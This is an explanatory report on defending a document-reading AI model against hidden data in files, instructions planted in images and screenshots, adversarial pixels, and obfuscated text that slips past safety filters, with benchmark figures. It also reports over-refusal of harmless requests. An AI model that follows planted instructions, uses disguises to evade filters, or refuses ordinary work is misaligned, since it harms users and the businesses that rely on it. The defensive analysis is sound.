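The easiest fix is to delete the metadata. This also protects privacy, since photographs can record where the user took them. However, a program that removes only Exif data may leave comments in the file or bytes after the end marker. Deletion can also remove the tag that sets a photograph's orientation, so the photograph may appear rotated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT image inputs FAQ* warns that the model may misread rotated text, and Anthropic gives a similar warning. The company should rotate the pixels before deleting the tag.

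Re-encoding is more thorough. A program decodes the image into pixels, then writes only those pixels to a new file. Koch and colleagues built a tool that does this using Pillow, a common image library, and ran it on 392 polyglot images selected at random from their collection. They inspected the resulting files by hand and found that the tool had removed the hidden content from all of them. If the images were representative, a failure rate of up to about 0.8% would still be consistent with that result at 95% confidence. The hidden files were harmless and came from the researchers' own generator, so an attacker who designed an image to survive re-encoding might succeed more often.

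Re-encoding doesn't remove a message that the attacker has built into the pixels. It could also carry out part of the attack if the new file format is chosen carelessly. In the Lazarus attack, converting the image from a compressed format to an uncompressed one exposed the malicious script.

The cleaning program also has to open a hostile file, and a flaw in its decoder could let the attacker take control of the program. Koch and colleagues mention two reported vulnerabilities in Pillow in 2022 and recommend running their tool in an isolated environment. Saving the image as a new JPEG can also blur small characters, which could cause the assistant to misread an account number on an invoice. Anthropic warns that heavy or repeated JPEG compression can make text difficult to read. A lossless format such as PNG avoids this but often produces larger files. The company may also need the supplier's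 original as evidence, so it can keep a copy in restricted storage and give the assistant only the cleaned version.

A service could instead leave images as they are and reject suspicious ones. Koch and colleagues wrote signature rules to detect extra content in images, but these missed about 18% of polyglots. They then trained a neural network, PolyConv, on raw bytes. Its F1 score, which combines how many polyglots a detector finds with how often its alarms are correct, was 99.2%, compared with 93.3% for the best existing tool. But about 96% of the test files were polyglots, which are rare among ordinary uploads, so the score doesn't show how many false alarms a busy service would have. A simple rule against data after the end marker would also reject harmless photographs, because some phones store a short video there.

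The last fix is to scan files as they leave the sandbox. By then, an assistant may have extracted a hidden program into a form a scanner can recognise. Only the provider can scan every file available for download from the sandbox, but the company can scan the files its employees save to their computers. Scanning delays downloads and may block security analysts who use the sandbox to study malware. It also won't detect new malware or a file the assistant has encoded for the recipient to decode later.

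Noever and McKee recommend automatically inspecting uploads for hidden data. A service should do this before the image reaches the model. Training the model to refuse suspicious file operations might stop some users, but it would also obstruct legitimate work and wouldn't remove the hidden data from the files.

### Later tests with Office documents

No later study seems to have repeated the EICAR image test on current services, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's sandbox still preserves the extra bytes. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) tested a similar problem with Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. An Office file contains many parts, and the software that extracts text for a model may read different parts from those a person sees. For example, Excel can store the number 1,000,000 and display it as $1,000, so a clerk would see $1,000 while the assistant might use 1,000,000.

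Li prepared files for five such mismatches and tested them on four chat assistants and four coding agents in October 2026. Each system had ten trials per mismatch, for 400 trials in all. The files contained no malicious code or instructions. An attack succeeded if the system adopted the misleading version without mentioning any discrepancy. This happened in 64% of all trials and 75% of trials with chat assistants, and every system failed on at least one mismatch.

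Products from the same company gave very different results. The files misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials but Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in only 24%. They misled Google's Gemini in 100% of trials and its coding agent, Antigravity, in 22%. The more resistant agents usually examined the parts of the package directly instead of relying on standard text extraction. To isolate the cause, Li gave three models the same question with either a misleading extraction or a correct one. All three always answered wrongly when given the misleading extraction and correctly when given the correct one. This suggests that a better model won't help much if the extraction software gives it the wrong text.

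This is stronger evidence than the EICAR experiment because Li repeated the trials and included correct versions for comparison. But Li used only a few documents for each mismatch, so the 64% does not measure how often ordinary documents mislead these systems. The underlying features are common, however. In a sample of 917 real spreadsheets, 7% contained a number whose displayed value differed materially from the stored one.

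Li's fix, Prism, reconstructs what a person would see and gives that version to the model. For most features it follows the rules of the Office format, which takes about half a millisecond per document. Where the layout is ambiguous, it draws the pages with two different programs and compares the results, which takes about 12 seconds. About 4% of spreadsheets and 21% of Word documents contain elements that may need this slower method, compared with 99% of presentations. A company that receives invoices as spreadsheets could therefore check nearly all of them without a noticeable delay. Prism corrected all five mismatches and flagged 5 of 193 harmless files. Li does not establish how well the slower method handles text too small for a person to see.

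## Text and instructions inside the picture

Cleaning an image file removes hidden data but leaves any text an attacker has written in the picture, such as a forbidden request or a planted instruction. A model that refuses a typed request sometimes answers the same request when it is written in an image.

A text filter receives only characters. If a user photographs a forbidden written request and types a harmless question about the photograph, the filter checks only the question. Even a filter that made no mistakes on typed text would let the request through, because the words in the photograph are never part of its input.

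Adding OCR gives the filter those words, but OCR software and the model may read the same picture differently. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B, the small open model that Shi also tested, OCR transcripts of pages that contained planted commands. When they corrected the errors inside the commands, the rate at which the model reproduced the exact text requested rose by 14 percentage points. The rate at which it attempted the commands rose by only 3 points, which could be chance. A model can therefore act on a garbled command that a filter looking for particular phrases misses.

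The model's own refusals may also be weaker for images if most of its refusal training used typed examples. Some of that training should carry over because models process words in images much like typed ones, but how much varies widely between models.

### Legible text

The simplest method is to put plain, readable text in an image. The attacker needs only an ordinary account that allows uploads. OCR followed by a text filter could catch the text, and so could a vision-language model acting as a judge. An image classifier probably wouldn't help, but an output filter could catch a harmful reply.

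In a Microsoft case study published in January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues played a hostile user who could reach a model only through its API, the connection that customers' software uses. They tried various techniques to obtain content that could help with illegal activities. The image input was much more vulnerable than the text input, as the model usually refused typed requests but often complied with requests placed in images. They attributed this to insufficient safety training.

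A single system is enough to prove that good results on typed text don't guarantee good results on images. Anyone who tests only the text box of a service that accepts pictures could miss a serious weakness, and the method takes few enough resources that any attacker could try it.

The case is much weaker evidence of how large the gap is. "Usually refused" and "often complied" could describe a rise in harmful replies from 5% to 30% or from 40% to 90%. Because Microsoft doesn't name the model, nobody else can repeat the test or check whether a later version fixed the problem. The cause is also uncertain, because the published account includes no control test in which the team typed the same request and attached a blank picture. The presence of any image might have changed the model's behaviour.

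### Text that people overlook

An attacker can also make the words hard for a person to notice, for example by printing them faintly or among other small print. A clerk reads only the parts of an invoice she needs, while the model's encoder processes every patch of the page. The attacker only has to get the picture to the model and doesn't need access to the model himself. Hiding the words matters mainly when somebody else uploads the picture, because a hostile user has no reason to hide text from himself.

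Text that is hard for people to notice also tends to be harder for the model to read, so an attacker has to find text that a person will miss but the model can still read. Liu and colleagues tested only visible text, and found that larger type and higher resolution both made Qwen3-VL-8B follow commands in page images more often. In some comparisons the rate rose by more than 25 percentage points. They also cite Balakrishnan and colleagues, who linked the success of such attacks to font size and image quality.

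Hiding instructions in an image's small print becomes easier when a provider raises its limit on image size, because text that used to blur during resizing now reaches the model intact. A company should repeat its image tests after such a change, even though it also makes the assistant better at reading genuine invoices.

OCR could catch overlooked text if it runs on a copy at least as sharp as the one the model receives. Some OCR programs first convert the image to pure black and white, which can erase pale letters that the model would still receive, so the company may need to raise the contrast beforehand. A vision-language model used as a judge could also read the text if it receives the image at the same size as the main model does.

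### Meaning split between image and caption

A picture and a message can also be harmful together when each is harmless alone. For example, a photograph of a rubbish skip becomes an insult when it is sent with a message about a team's new office. The attacker again needs only a normal account, and only a filter that judges the picture and the message together could catch the insult.

According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, ShieldGemma 2 takes an image and an instruction that defines a policy, and returns a probability of "Yes" or "No". Its inputs don't include the user's typed message. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, a picture generator, OpenAI uses a safety model that accepts both text and images to check everything the user supplies and then the finished picture. Such a filter could in principle recognise the insult. A filter that checks only the reply might not, because the reply could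 be harmless even when the message isn't.

### Small pixel changes computed against a model

Some attacks use no words at all. A vision-language model calculates how likely each reply is from the pixel values and the typed question. Someone who has the model's weights can therefore work out how a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the probability of a chosen reply, and repeat the calculation until the changes add up. The attacker looks for a pattern of changes δ that solves:

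maximise p(y | x + δ, q), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Here x is the original picture, q is the typed question, y is the reply the attacker wants, and ε is a limit small enough that people don't notice the difference.

This method requires far more access than the others. The attacker needs the target's weights, or the weights of a similar open model and some luck that the pattern also works on the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the calculations also take a lot of computing power, and that they often do just as well with simple techniques. They cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of web pages that had evaded a phishing detector. Among 100 pages that may have been designed to fool it, the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping pictures and stretching logos.

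Changing a model's answer is also easier than making the model say what the attacker wants. *VisInject* (2026) scores these two outcomes separately for patterns meant to work on many pictures. Its judge found a partial injection in 17 of 6,615 pairs of replies (about 0.3%), meaning that the reply contained the kind of content the attacker wanted but not the exact phrase. A tester who counted every altered answer as a success could greatly overstate the attacker's control.

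OCR doesn't help here because there are no words to transcribe. An output filter is the most promising design because it checks the reply regardless of what caused it. Resizing or re-encoding the picture changes the pixel values and may break a fragile pattern, but an attacker who knows how the service resizes pictures can design the pattern to survive it.

A company could also add random noise to every upload, but this might make the model less useful. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tested 18 vision-language models for unnecessary refusals, found them overly sensitive to harmless noise in images.

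### How often models refuse requests in pictures

Early benchmarks such as MM-SafetyBench (2024) and FigStep tested whether pictures could get harmful answers from models trained to refuse. The more recent *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares typed and pictured requests. It tested ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 472 harmful requests, some from MM-SafetyBench.

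The researchers tested each harmful request with three kinds of typed question and eight image conditions. The typed question was the request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity in the picture. The image conditions included no image, a blank image, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and a picture of the written request in one of three styles. This produced about 11,300 replies per model, which GPT-4o labelled as refusals or compliance.

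The table shows how often each model refused. The images in the second and third results columns came with the neutral question, so any harmful meaning had to come from the picture.

| Model | Typed request, no image | Request written in the image | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
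| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.1% | 55.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

On average, the models refused 93% of typed requests, 88% of requests written in an image and 65% of harmful pictures. For most of these models, refusal training therefore carried over fairly well to text in images, but much less to pictures without words. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on how much harmful text the model can extract from the image.

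The difference may exaggerate the danger of wordless pictures. A picture may show what someone wants to do less clearly than a sentence can, and a model that interprets it as harmless will describe harmless steps. GPT-4o would label that reply as compliance, even though it doesn't help anyone do harm.

Among Qwen models of similar size, the gap between refusals of typed and pictured requests shrank with each generation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused pictured requests about 12 points less often than typed ones, Qwen3-VL-8B 2 points less often, and Qwen3.5-9B slightly more often. But the "thinking" variant of Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons at length before it answers, refused only 51% of harmful pictures, while the ordinary version refused 93%. A company that switches on reasoning to get better answers should test refusals again.

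An image can also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request that the user types in full. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals fell from 91% to 77% when a harmful picture accompanied the request, and in about half the cases that changed, the model mentioned the picture before complying. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals rose from 86% without an image to 96% with a blank one, so a test like Microsoft's needs a blank picture for comparison.

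*MMAligner* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Across four open models, the average refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by 31.61% when a request combined text and an image. Two of the four, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, refused fewer than 5% of the combined requests. Two other models compared the versions and rated at least 97% of the unsafe pairs as having the same intent, so vaguer requests probably don't explain the drop. Model age probably explains part of the difference, since LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT are older than any model in the table.

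Stricter refusal can also block harmless requests from ordinary users. When Li and colleagues paired a harmless, unrelated question with an image containing a harmful request, the models refused between 11% and 60% of the time. Without an image, they refused at most 6% of such questions. An employee who asks about the date on a threatening letter might therefore get no answer. *DUAL-Bench* also scored models on safe completion, which broadly means helping with the acceptable part of a request without supplying anything harmful. The best model did this in 12.9% of cases, and the developer's approach to safety training mattered more than the model's size.

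For the large commercial models, the evidence comes mostly from their developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests with forbidden requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally gave safe replies more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The one decline, on hate, was not statistically significant. OpenAI ran these tests without the filters that normally surround the model, so they measure the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's metric counts a plain refusal as safe, which makes it much easier to satisfy than the *DUAL-Bench* metric, although both are called safe completion.

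The gap between typed requests and requests in images has therefore narrowed in the best recent open models, at least for legible text, but remains wide for some models and for harmful pictures without words. GPT-6 Astra has improved on images, but OpenAI doesn't compare its image results with results for the same requests in typed form, so it's unclear whether its gap has narrowed. The gap could even have widened if the model's handling of typed requests improved faster.

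### Planted instructions in document images

In all of these tests, the user wants the forbidden reply, but the clerk with the doctored invoice wants an honest one. Her assistant has to treat the supplier's sentence about a new bank account as information, not as an instruction from the company.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 191 documents, each with a question about its contents. They gave the models each document as typed text and as page images, with the same planted command in both versions. The commands were harmless. One told the model to add a marker after its answer, another to put the answer in a particular format, and another to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The standing instructions told the model to treat the document as untrusted.

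The table shows how often six models carried out each command, first from typed text and then from an image.

| Model | Add a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% / 5% | 72% / 11% | 99% / 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% / 0% | 72% / 0% | 30% / 1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 1% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% / 47% | 98% / 60% | 31% / 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% / 4% | 62% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
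| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% / 1% | 89% / 7% | 4% / 0% |

Images were safer than typed text here, the opposite of Microsoft's result with a hostile user, but the protection was uneven. Qwen rarely followed commands in images to add a marker, but it followed 78% of those to replace its whole answer. A tester who tried only the marker would have judged Qwen fairly resistant.

Poor reading explains only part of the protection. In a separate test on 90 of the documents, Gemini correctly transcribed 91% of the pictured commands to add a marker but carried out only 38%. For commands to change the format, the figures were 98% and 58%. GPT-5-nano transcribed slightly more than half of the commands and carried out none. When the researchers changed the user's message to permit the operation in the document, but left the page unchanged, Gemini followed every command of both kinds.

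The invoice assistant might ignore a planted instruction when the clerk asks for the total but follow it when she asks for the supplier's details to be updated, because her ordinary request may amount to permission. The company should therefore test doctored invoices with every task the assistant performs. The experiment doesn't show how often a payment would be misdirected, since none of its commands involved money or tools.

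An attacker can also try more than once, and a supplier who sends an invoice every month could realistically make several attempts. Liu and colleagues wrote several versions of each command, placed them on a separate page and counted the attack on a document as successful if any version worked. With one version, Qwen added the exact marker 37 percentage points less often when the command was in an image than when it was in text. With eight versions, the difference was 3 points, and the format command worked on every document in both forms. Gemini also lost most of its extra resistance to images on those two commands, while GPT-5-nano remained much more resistant to images than to text.

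*Render Before Reading*, a 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues that Liu and colleagues cite, proposes converting untrusted text into images to make planted commands less effective. The conversion lowered some models' scores more than others. On the original questions, all six models scored at least 93% of their text score when reading images. When an answer required two separate passages, Qwen scored 62% of its text score and GPT-5-nano 89%, while the other four scored at least 97%. Invoices often require combining passages, for example when the total is on one page and the discount on another.

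Converting page images to text can increase the risk. On 89 documents, Qwen carried out the marker and format commands in 1% of trials with page images, but in 42% of trials when it received an OCR transcript instead. A company that runs OCR for its injection detector should therefore be cautious about also giving the transcript to the model. The transcript may help the model read small print, but it also removes whatever protection the image provided.

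Liu and colleagues also looked for where Qwen held the command by preventing the rest of the model's input from drawing on the tokens at the command's position. Typed commands then stopped working completely, but the success rate of pictured commands fell only from 53% to 47% for adding a marker and from 79% to 76% for changing the format. Pictured commands stopped working when the researchers blocked the whole page, so the encoder had apparently spread the command into visual tokens elsewhere on the page.

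A developer who wants to remove a suspicious sentence from an image should cover the pixels before the encoder processes them, because telling the model afterwards to ignore that area may be too late.

### Instructions in screenshots

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. If the invoice assistant collected bills from suppliers' websites this way, anyone who could put text on those pages could try to redirect the assistant. The attacker wouldn't need an account with the company or the AI provider. Adaptive attacks don't require the model's weights either. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) illustrates this with a visual prompt injection that treats the model as a black box.

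Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, against an automated attacker in 14 computer-use scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. With extended thinking and no additional safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 7.14% for Claude Opus 4.8. All the successes against Opus 5 came from one scenario, where about 15 of the 200 attempts succeeded, or 7.5%. A company whose assistant resembled that scenario would face a much higher risk than the 0.54% average.

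OpenAI also reports large improvements. In its own tests of indirect injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, an attacker with 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of success against Astra and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic used an earlier set of 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan and reports a 2.0% attack success rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts. Its figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. Anthropic measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% on its set, while OpenAI measured 27.0% on the larger one. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without them. Google has disclosed less. According to VentureBeat, Google claimed greater resistance to prompt injection in its Gemini 3 model card but gave no absolute success rates.

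None of these figures separates instructions in images from instructions in text. Anthropic's browser test covers both, with 129 environments in which the model encounters the attack through screenshots or by reading the page, but it reports the results together. Without additional safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate was 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93%, the lowest, for Claude Sonnet 5. A company therefore can't assume that the strongest model in a range is the safest one for browsing suppliers' websites.

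Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions and a detector that checks incoming material for planted instructions. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 environments, with ten attempts at each. If those environments were a random sample of the ones an assistant might encounter, the same attacker could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of all such environments, at 95% confidence.

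## Disguised text and the gap between filter and model

A text filter receives typed words in full, unlike words in a picture, but it can still miss them if they are in a form that the model can interpret and the filter can't. Disguising content this way is called obfuscation. A large language model can read misspellings, unusual lettering, dozens of languages and many codes because its training text included them. A disguise is no use to an attacker if the model can't read it either, so a tester looks for forms that only the model can interpret.

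Such forms aren't hard to find. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, tested six detectors of prompt injection and jailbreaks, and the evasion rate reached 100% in some cases.

### Why the filter understands less than the model

A provider runs its filter on every request, so it has a strong reason to keep the filter small and fast. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a filter built from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, guarded the much larger Claude Opus 4. This difference in size matters because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger models can often read encoded text that smaller ones can't. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger ones consistently caught more attacks.

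*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no fast filter could close this gap. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing to solve. A model that runs for long enough can solve the puzzle and follow the harmful instruction inside, but a filter that runs much faster can't distinguish the puzzle from an innocent prompt. The proof assumes that secure puzzles of this kind exist, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Their result rules out a general guarantee for fast filters, but it doesn't show how often commercial filters fail.

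The filter may also split text into tokens differently than the model does. A common word is often a single token, but one unusual character can break it into several rare pieces. A small filter whose training data contained few such pieces may not connect them with the word. Some older classifiers replace any character outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, which discards the character.

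The model also receives more of the conversation than Azure's harmful-content filters, which check only the latest message. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* reports that criminals divided their work so that no single request looked harmful. The evidence comes from prompt logs that Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, recovered from attackers' computers. Cisco Talos' *keep going bro youve got this* found no sophisticated encoding in those logs, so these attackers apparently got what they wanted without it. But more careful criminals may leave fewer logs, so the sample could understate how often attackers use elaborate disguises.

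An assistant with a code sandbox can also run programs to recover text that neither it nor the filter could read directly. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts*, researchers believe this is why filters that scan only static text missed encrypted instructions in August 2026.

Disguising a request can also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% on plain questions to 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another. The second score is only slightly better than guessing among the four options, which would score about 25%. But the large difference between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

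### What normalisation repairs

The main fix is normalisation, which converts text to one standard form before the filter checks it. Normalisation relies on Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's writing systems. Many characters have variants with their own numbers, so a filter may treat two versions of the same word as unrelated.

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines compatibility normalisation, which replaces many of these variants with ordinary characters. For example, it turns full-width letters, the wide Latin letters common in East Asian text, into plain ones. It leaves look-alike letters from other alphabets unchanged because they are separate letters, not variants.

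The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) provides a confusable mapping for look-alikes, which replaces each character with a representative of the group of characters that resemble it and removes invisible characters. Two strings are confusable under the standard if they produce the same result. The table shows what happens to the harmless word "scope" when a filter applies both conversions in turn.

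| How the word is written | After compatibility normalisation | After confusable mapping as well |
|---|---|---|
| scope (plain Latin letters) | scope | scope |
| ｓｃｏｐｅ (full-width letters) | scope | scope |
| ѕсоре (Cyrillic letters) | ѕсоре (still Cyrillic) | scope |

The order of the two conversions can affect the result. In a software blog post, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo counts about 6,565 characters in the confusable list, 31 of which the two conversions treat differently. They can conflict on the long s of old printing, for example, because it stands for an s but looks more like an f.

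Both conversions can damage ordinary text. Compatibility normalisation changes the character ¼ to 1/4, so an invoice for 2¼ hours would read 21/4 hours, which equals 5¼. The Unicode Consortium warns that this conversion must not be "blindly applied to arbitrary text". Confusable mapping changes the digit 1 to a lowercase l, which would corrupt an account number.

The service could give the converted text to both the filter and the model so that they receive the same characters, but the model might then bill the wrong number of hours. For an accounts assistant, it would be safer to give the model the original text and have the filter check both versions, though this doubles the filter's work.

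A tester can use harmless text to check whether a filter normalises its input. If the filter accepts custom blocked words, the company can add "scope" to the list in a test account, and the tester can submit the three versions in the table. If the filter blocks only the first, it probably doesn't normalise its input.

### What normalisation costs multilingual users

Some languages need invisible characters that a filter might remove. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with one of these characters and "names of" without it. Sinhala, one of Sri Lanka's official languages, uses another to write the country's name correctly. A filter that deletes these characters may misread the text, and one that treats them as signs of an attack will flag ordinary writing.

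Look-alike letters cause more false alarms. The Unicode Consortium warns that checking whether a string has a look-alike in another alphabet is likely to flag many legitimate Latin or Cyrillic strings. In Russian, one word for "and" and the usual words for "about" and "with" are each a single letter that looks like a Latin one. A filter that treated every such word as an attack would flag a large share of Russian invoices.

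Flagging only words that mix alphabets would let most Russian text through, but it would miss the Cyrillic "ѕсоре", whose letters all come from one alphabet, and it could flag a unit such as μm, which combines a Greek and a Latin letter. The standard is mainly for identifiers such as web addresses and account names, where software can reject an odd string and ask for another. A company can't easily ask its suppliers to avoid certain letters, so it should measure false alarms on genuine invoices in each language it receives.

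### Decoding before inspection

Normalisation deals with individual characters, while an encoding rewrites a whole text according to a rule. Email software does this when it turns an attachment into letters and digits. A service can look for common encodings, reverse them and send the decoded text to the filter along with the original.

No service can cover every encoding, because people can always invent new ones and explain them to the model. One encoding can also contain another, and encrypted text is unreadable without a key. A metaphor or paraphrase can also disguise a request, and it follows no fixed rule that the service could reverse.

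Trying many decoders takes time. If a service tried ten decoders on a message and then all ten on each result, it could produce 10 + 100 = 110 extra versions. Most decoders would fail immediately on ordinary text, so there would usually be far fewer. But at Microsoft's estimate of 50 to 100 milliseconds per check, checking even four extra versions one after another would add 200 to 400 milliseconds. Checking them simultaneously would reduce the delay but not the amount of computation.

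Checking each extra version also adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵) of harmless messages when checking the original and four decoded versions of each. The true figure would probably be lower, because versions of the same message are related. Product codes are a particular risk, because a decoder may mistake them for encoded text and produce nonsense that the filter flags.

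A service could instead block anything its filter can't interpret. This would stop many unfamiliar encodings, but it would most affect people who write in languages the filter handles poorly. A company using Azure's filters this way could block many genuine invoices in languages other than the eight Microsoft has tested.

### Training filters to recognise disguises

A filter that is a language model can learn to interpret disguised text without a separate decoder, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of each. They translated, paraphrased and disguised the examples, then used them to train one filter to check prompts and another to check replies as the main model writes them.

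They tested a version with small filters on jailbreak attempts that used methods and disguises absent from this training. With the filters, the system refused more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. This suggests that filters can learn to recognise unfamiliar disguises, although the attempts covered only ten questions about chemical weapons.

The filters raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The rise in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher would see a larger increase than the average.

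In an earlier prototype, the filters were closer in capability to the model they guarded, because the researchers built them from that same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks, nobody submitted a method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Filters that strict would stop many attacks however capable they were, so the result doesn't show how much of the protection came from their capability.

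Checking replies also helped. On a sample of prompts from the same programme, 14% of attacks succeeded against the model's safety training alone. Adding the prompt filter cut this to 2%. Adding the reply filter cut it further to 0.5%, stopping about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt filter.

### Checking the prompt and reply together

A reply can also be disguised, and sometimes it makes sense only when read with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that exploited this, because the older reply filter didn't receive the prompt. They replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt while the model is still generating it.

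This cost 50% more than the older system, so they next tried a cascade, in which a cheap filter checks everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a better one. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the protected model's own internal activity:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The term h is a list of numbers that describes the model's activity at the current token, and w and b are learned in training. The function σ converts the result to a probability p that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter.

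The probe narrows the gap directly because it uses the same tokens as the model and whatever the model has already computed about their meaning. It also made rather different mistakes from the separate classifier, so combining the two worked better than using either alone. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers. A company that rents a model through a cloud service usually can't add its own probe because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

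The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older system | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
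| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large, but the evidence of better protection is weaker because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. They found 13 in about 695,000 queries to the older system and one in about 198,000 queries to the final system. At the older system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 in the final system on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes the queries were independent, but testers build on earlier attempts. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

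Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that refusals fell to 0.05%, from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. In their own comparison, however, the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop probably comes from differences in training and thresholds rather than the new design.

### Harm that a capable filter still can't recognise

Ball and colleagues question the value of making an outside filter as capable as the model. They argue that a company could use such a filter in place of the model, and somebody would still have to make sure the filter was safe. The probe partly avoids this objection because it uses the model's own processing and adds almost no computation. The probe is also consistent with their proofs, which cover filters without access to the model's internals.

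They also prove that checking replies can fail even when the filter has more computing time than the model, if the harm in a reply is hard to recognise. The invoice assistant has a simpler version of this problem, because the wording of a draft payment doesn't show whether the new bank account came from the supplier or a fraudster. To find out, a filter would have to check the account against a record that the invoice's author can't change.

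## How to score a test when the same input can give different results

In the test plan for the invoice assistant, the tester submits each of ten doctored invoices 20 times. Suppose 8 of the 200 runs redirect a payment. The attack success rate is the share of tries that achieve the forbidden result, so it depends on what counts as a try. An attempt is one submission, a prompt is one input (here, one invoice), and an objective is what the attacker wants, such as a redirected payment.

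### What the rate counts

The table shows the success rate for each unit in two cases, one where eight different invoices each worked once and one where a single invoice worked eight times. A prompt or objective counts as a success if any attempt at it worked.

| Unit | Eight invoices worked once each | One invoice worked eight times |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 8 of 200 (4%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Prompt | 8 of 10 (80%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
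| Objective | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

All these figures are correct, but comparing 4% from one report with 80% from another would be meaningless. The score also depends on how attempts are combined. *The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes between two rules. The first counts a prompt as successful if any attempt succeeds, which suits an attacker who needs only one success. The second counts it only if every attempt succeeds, which measures how reliable the attack is. An invoice that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 3% chance of succeeding in all five.

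Published comparisons sometimes mix these units. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The newer method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the older one had one. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

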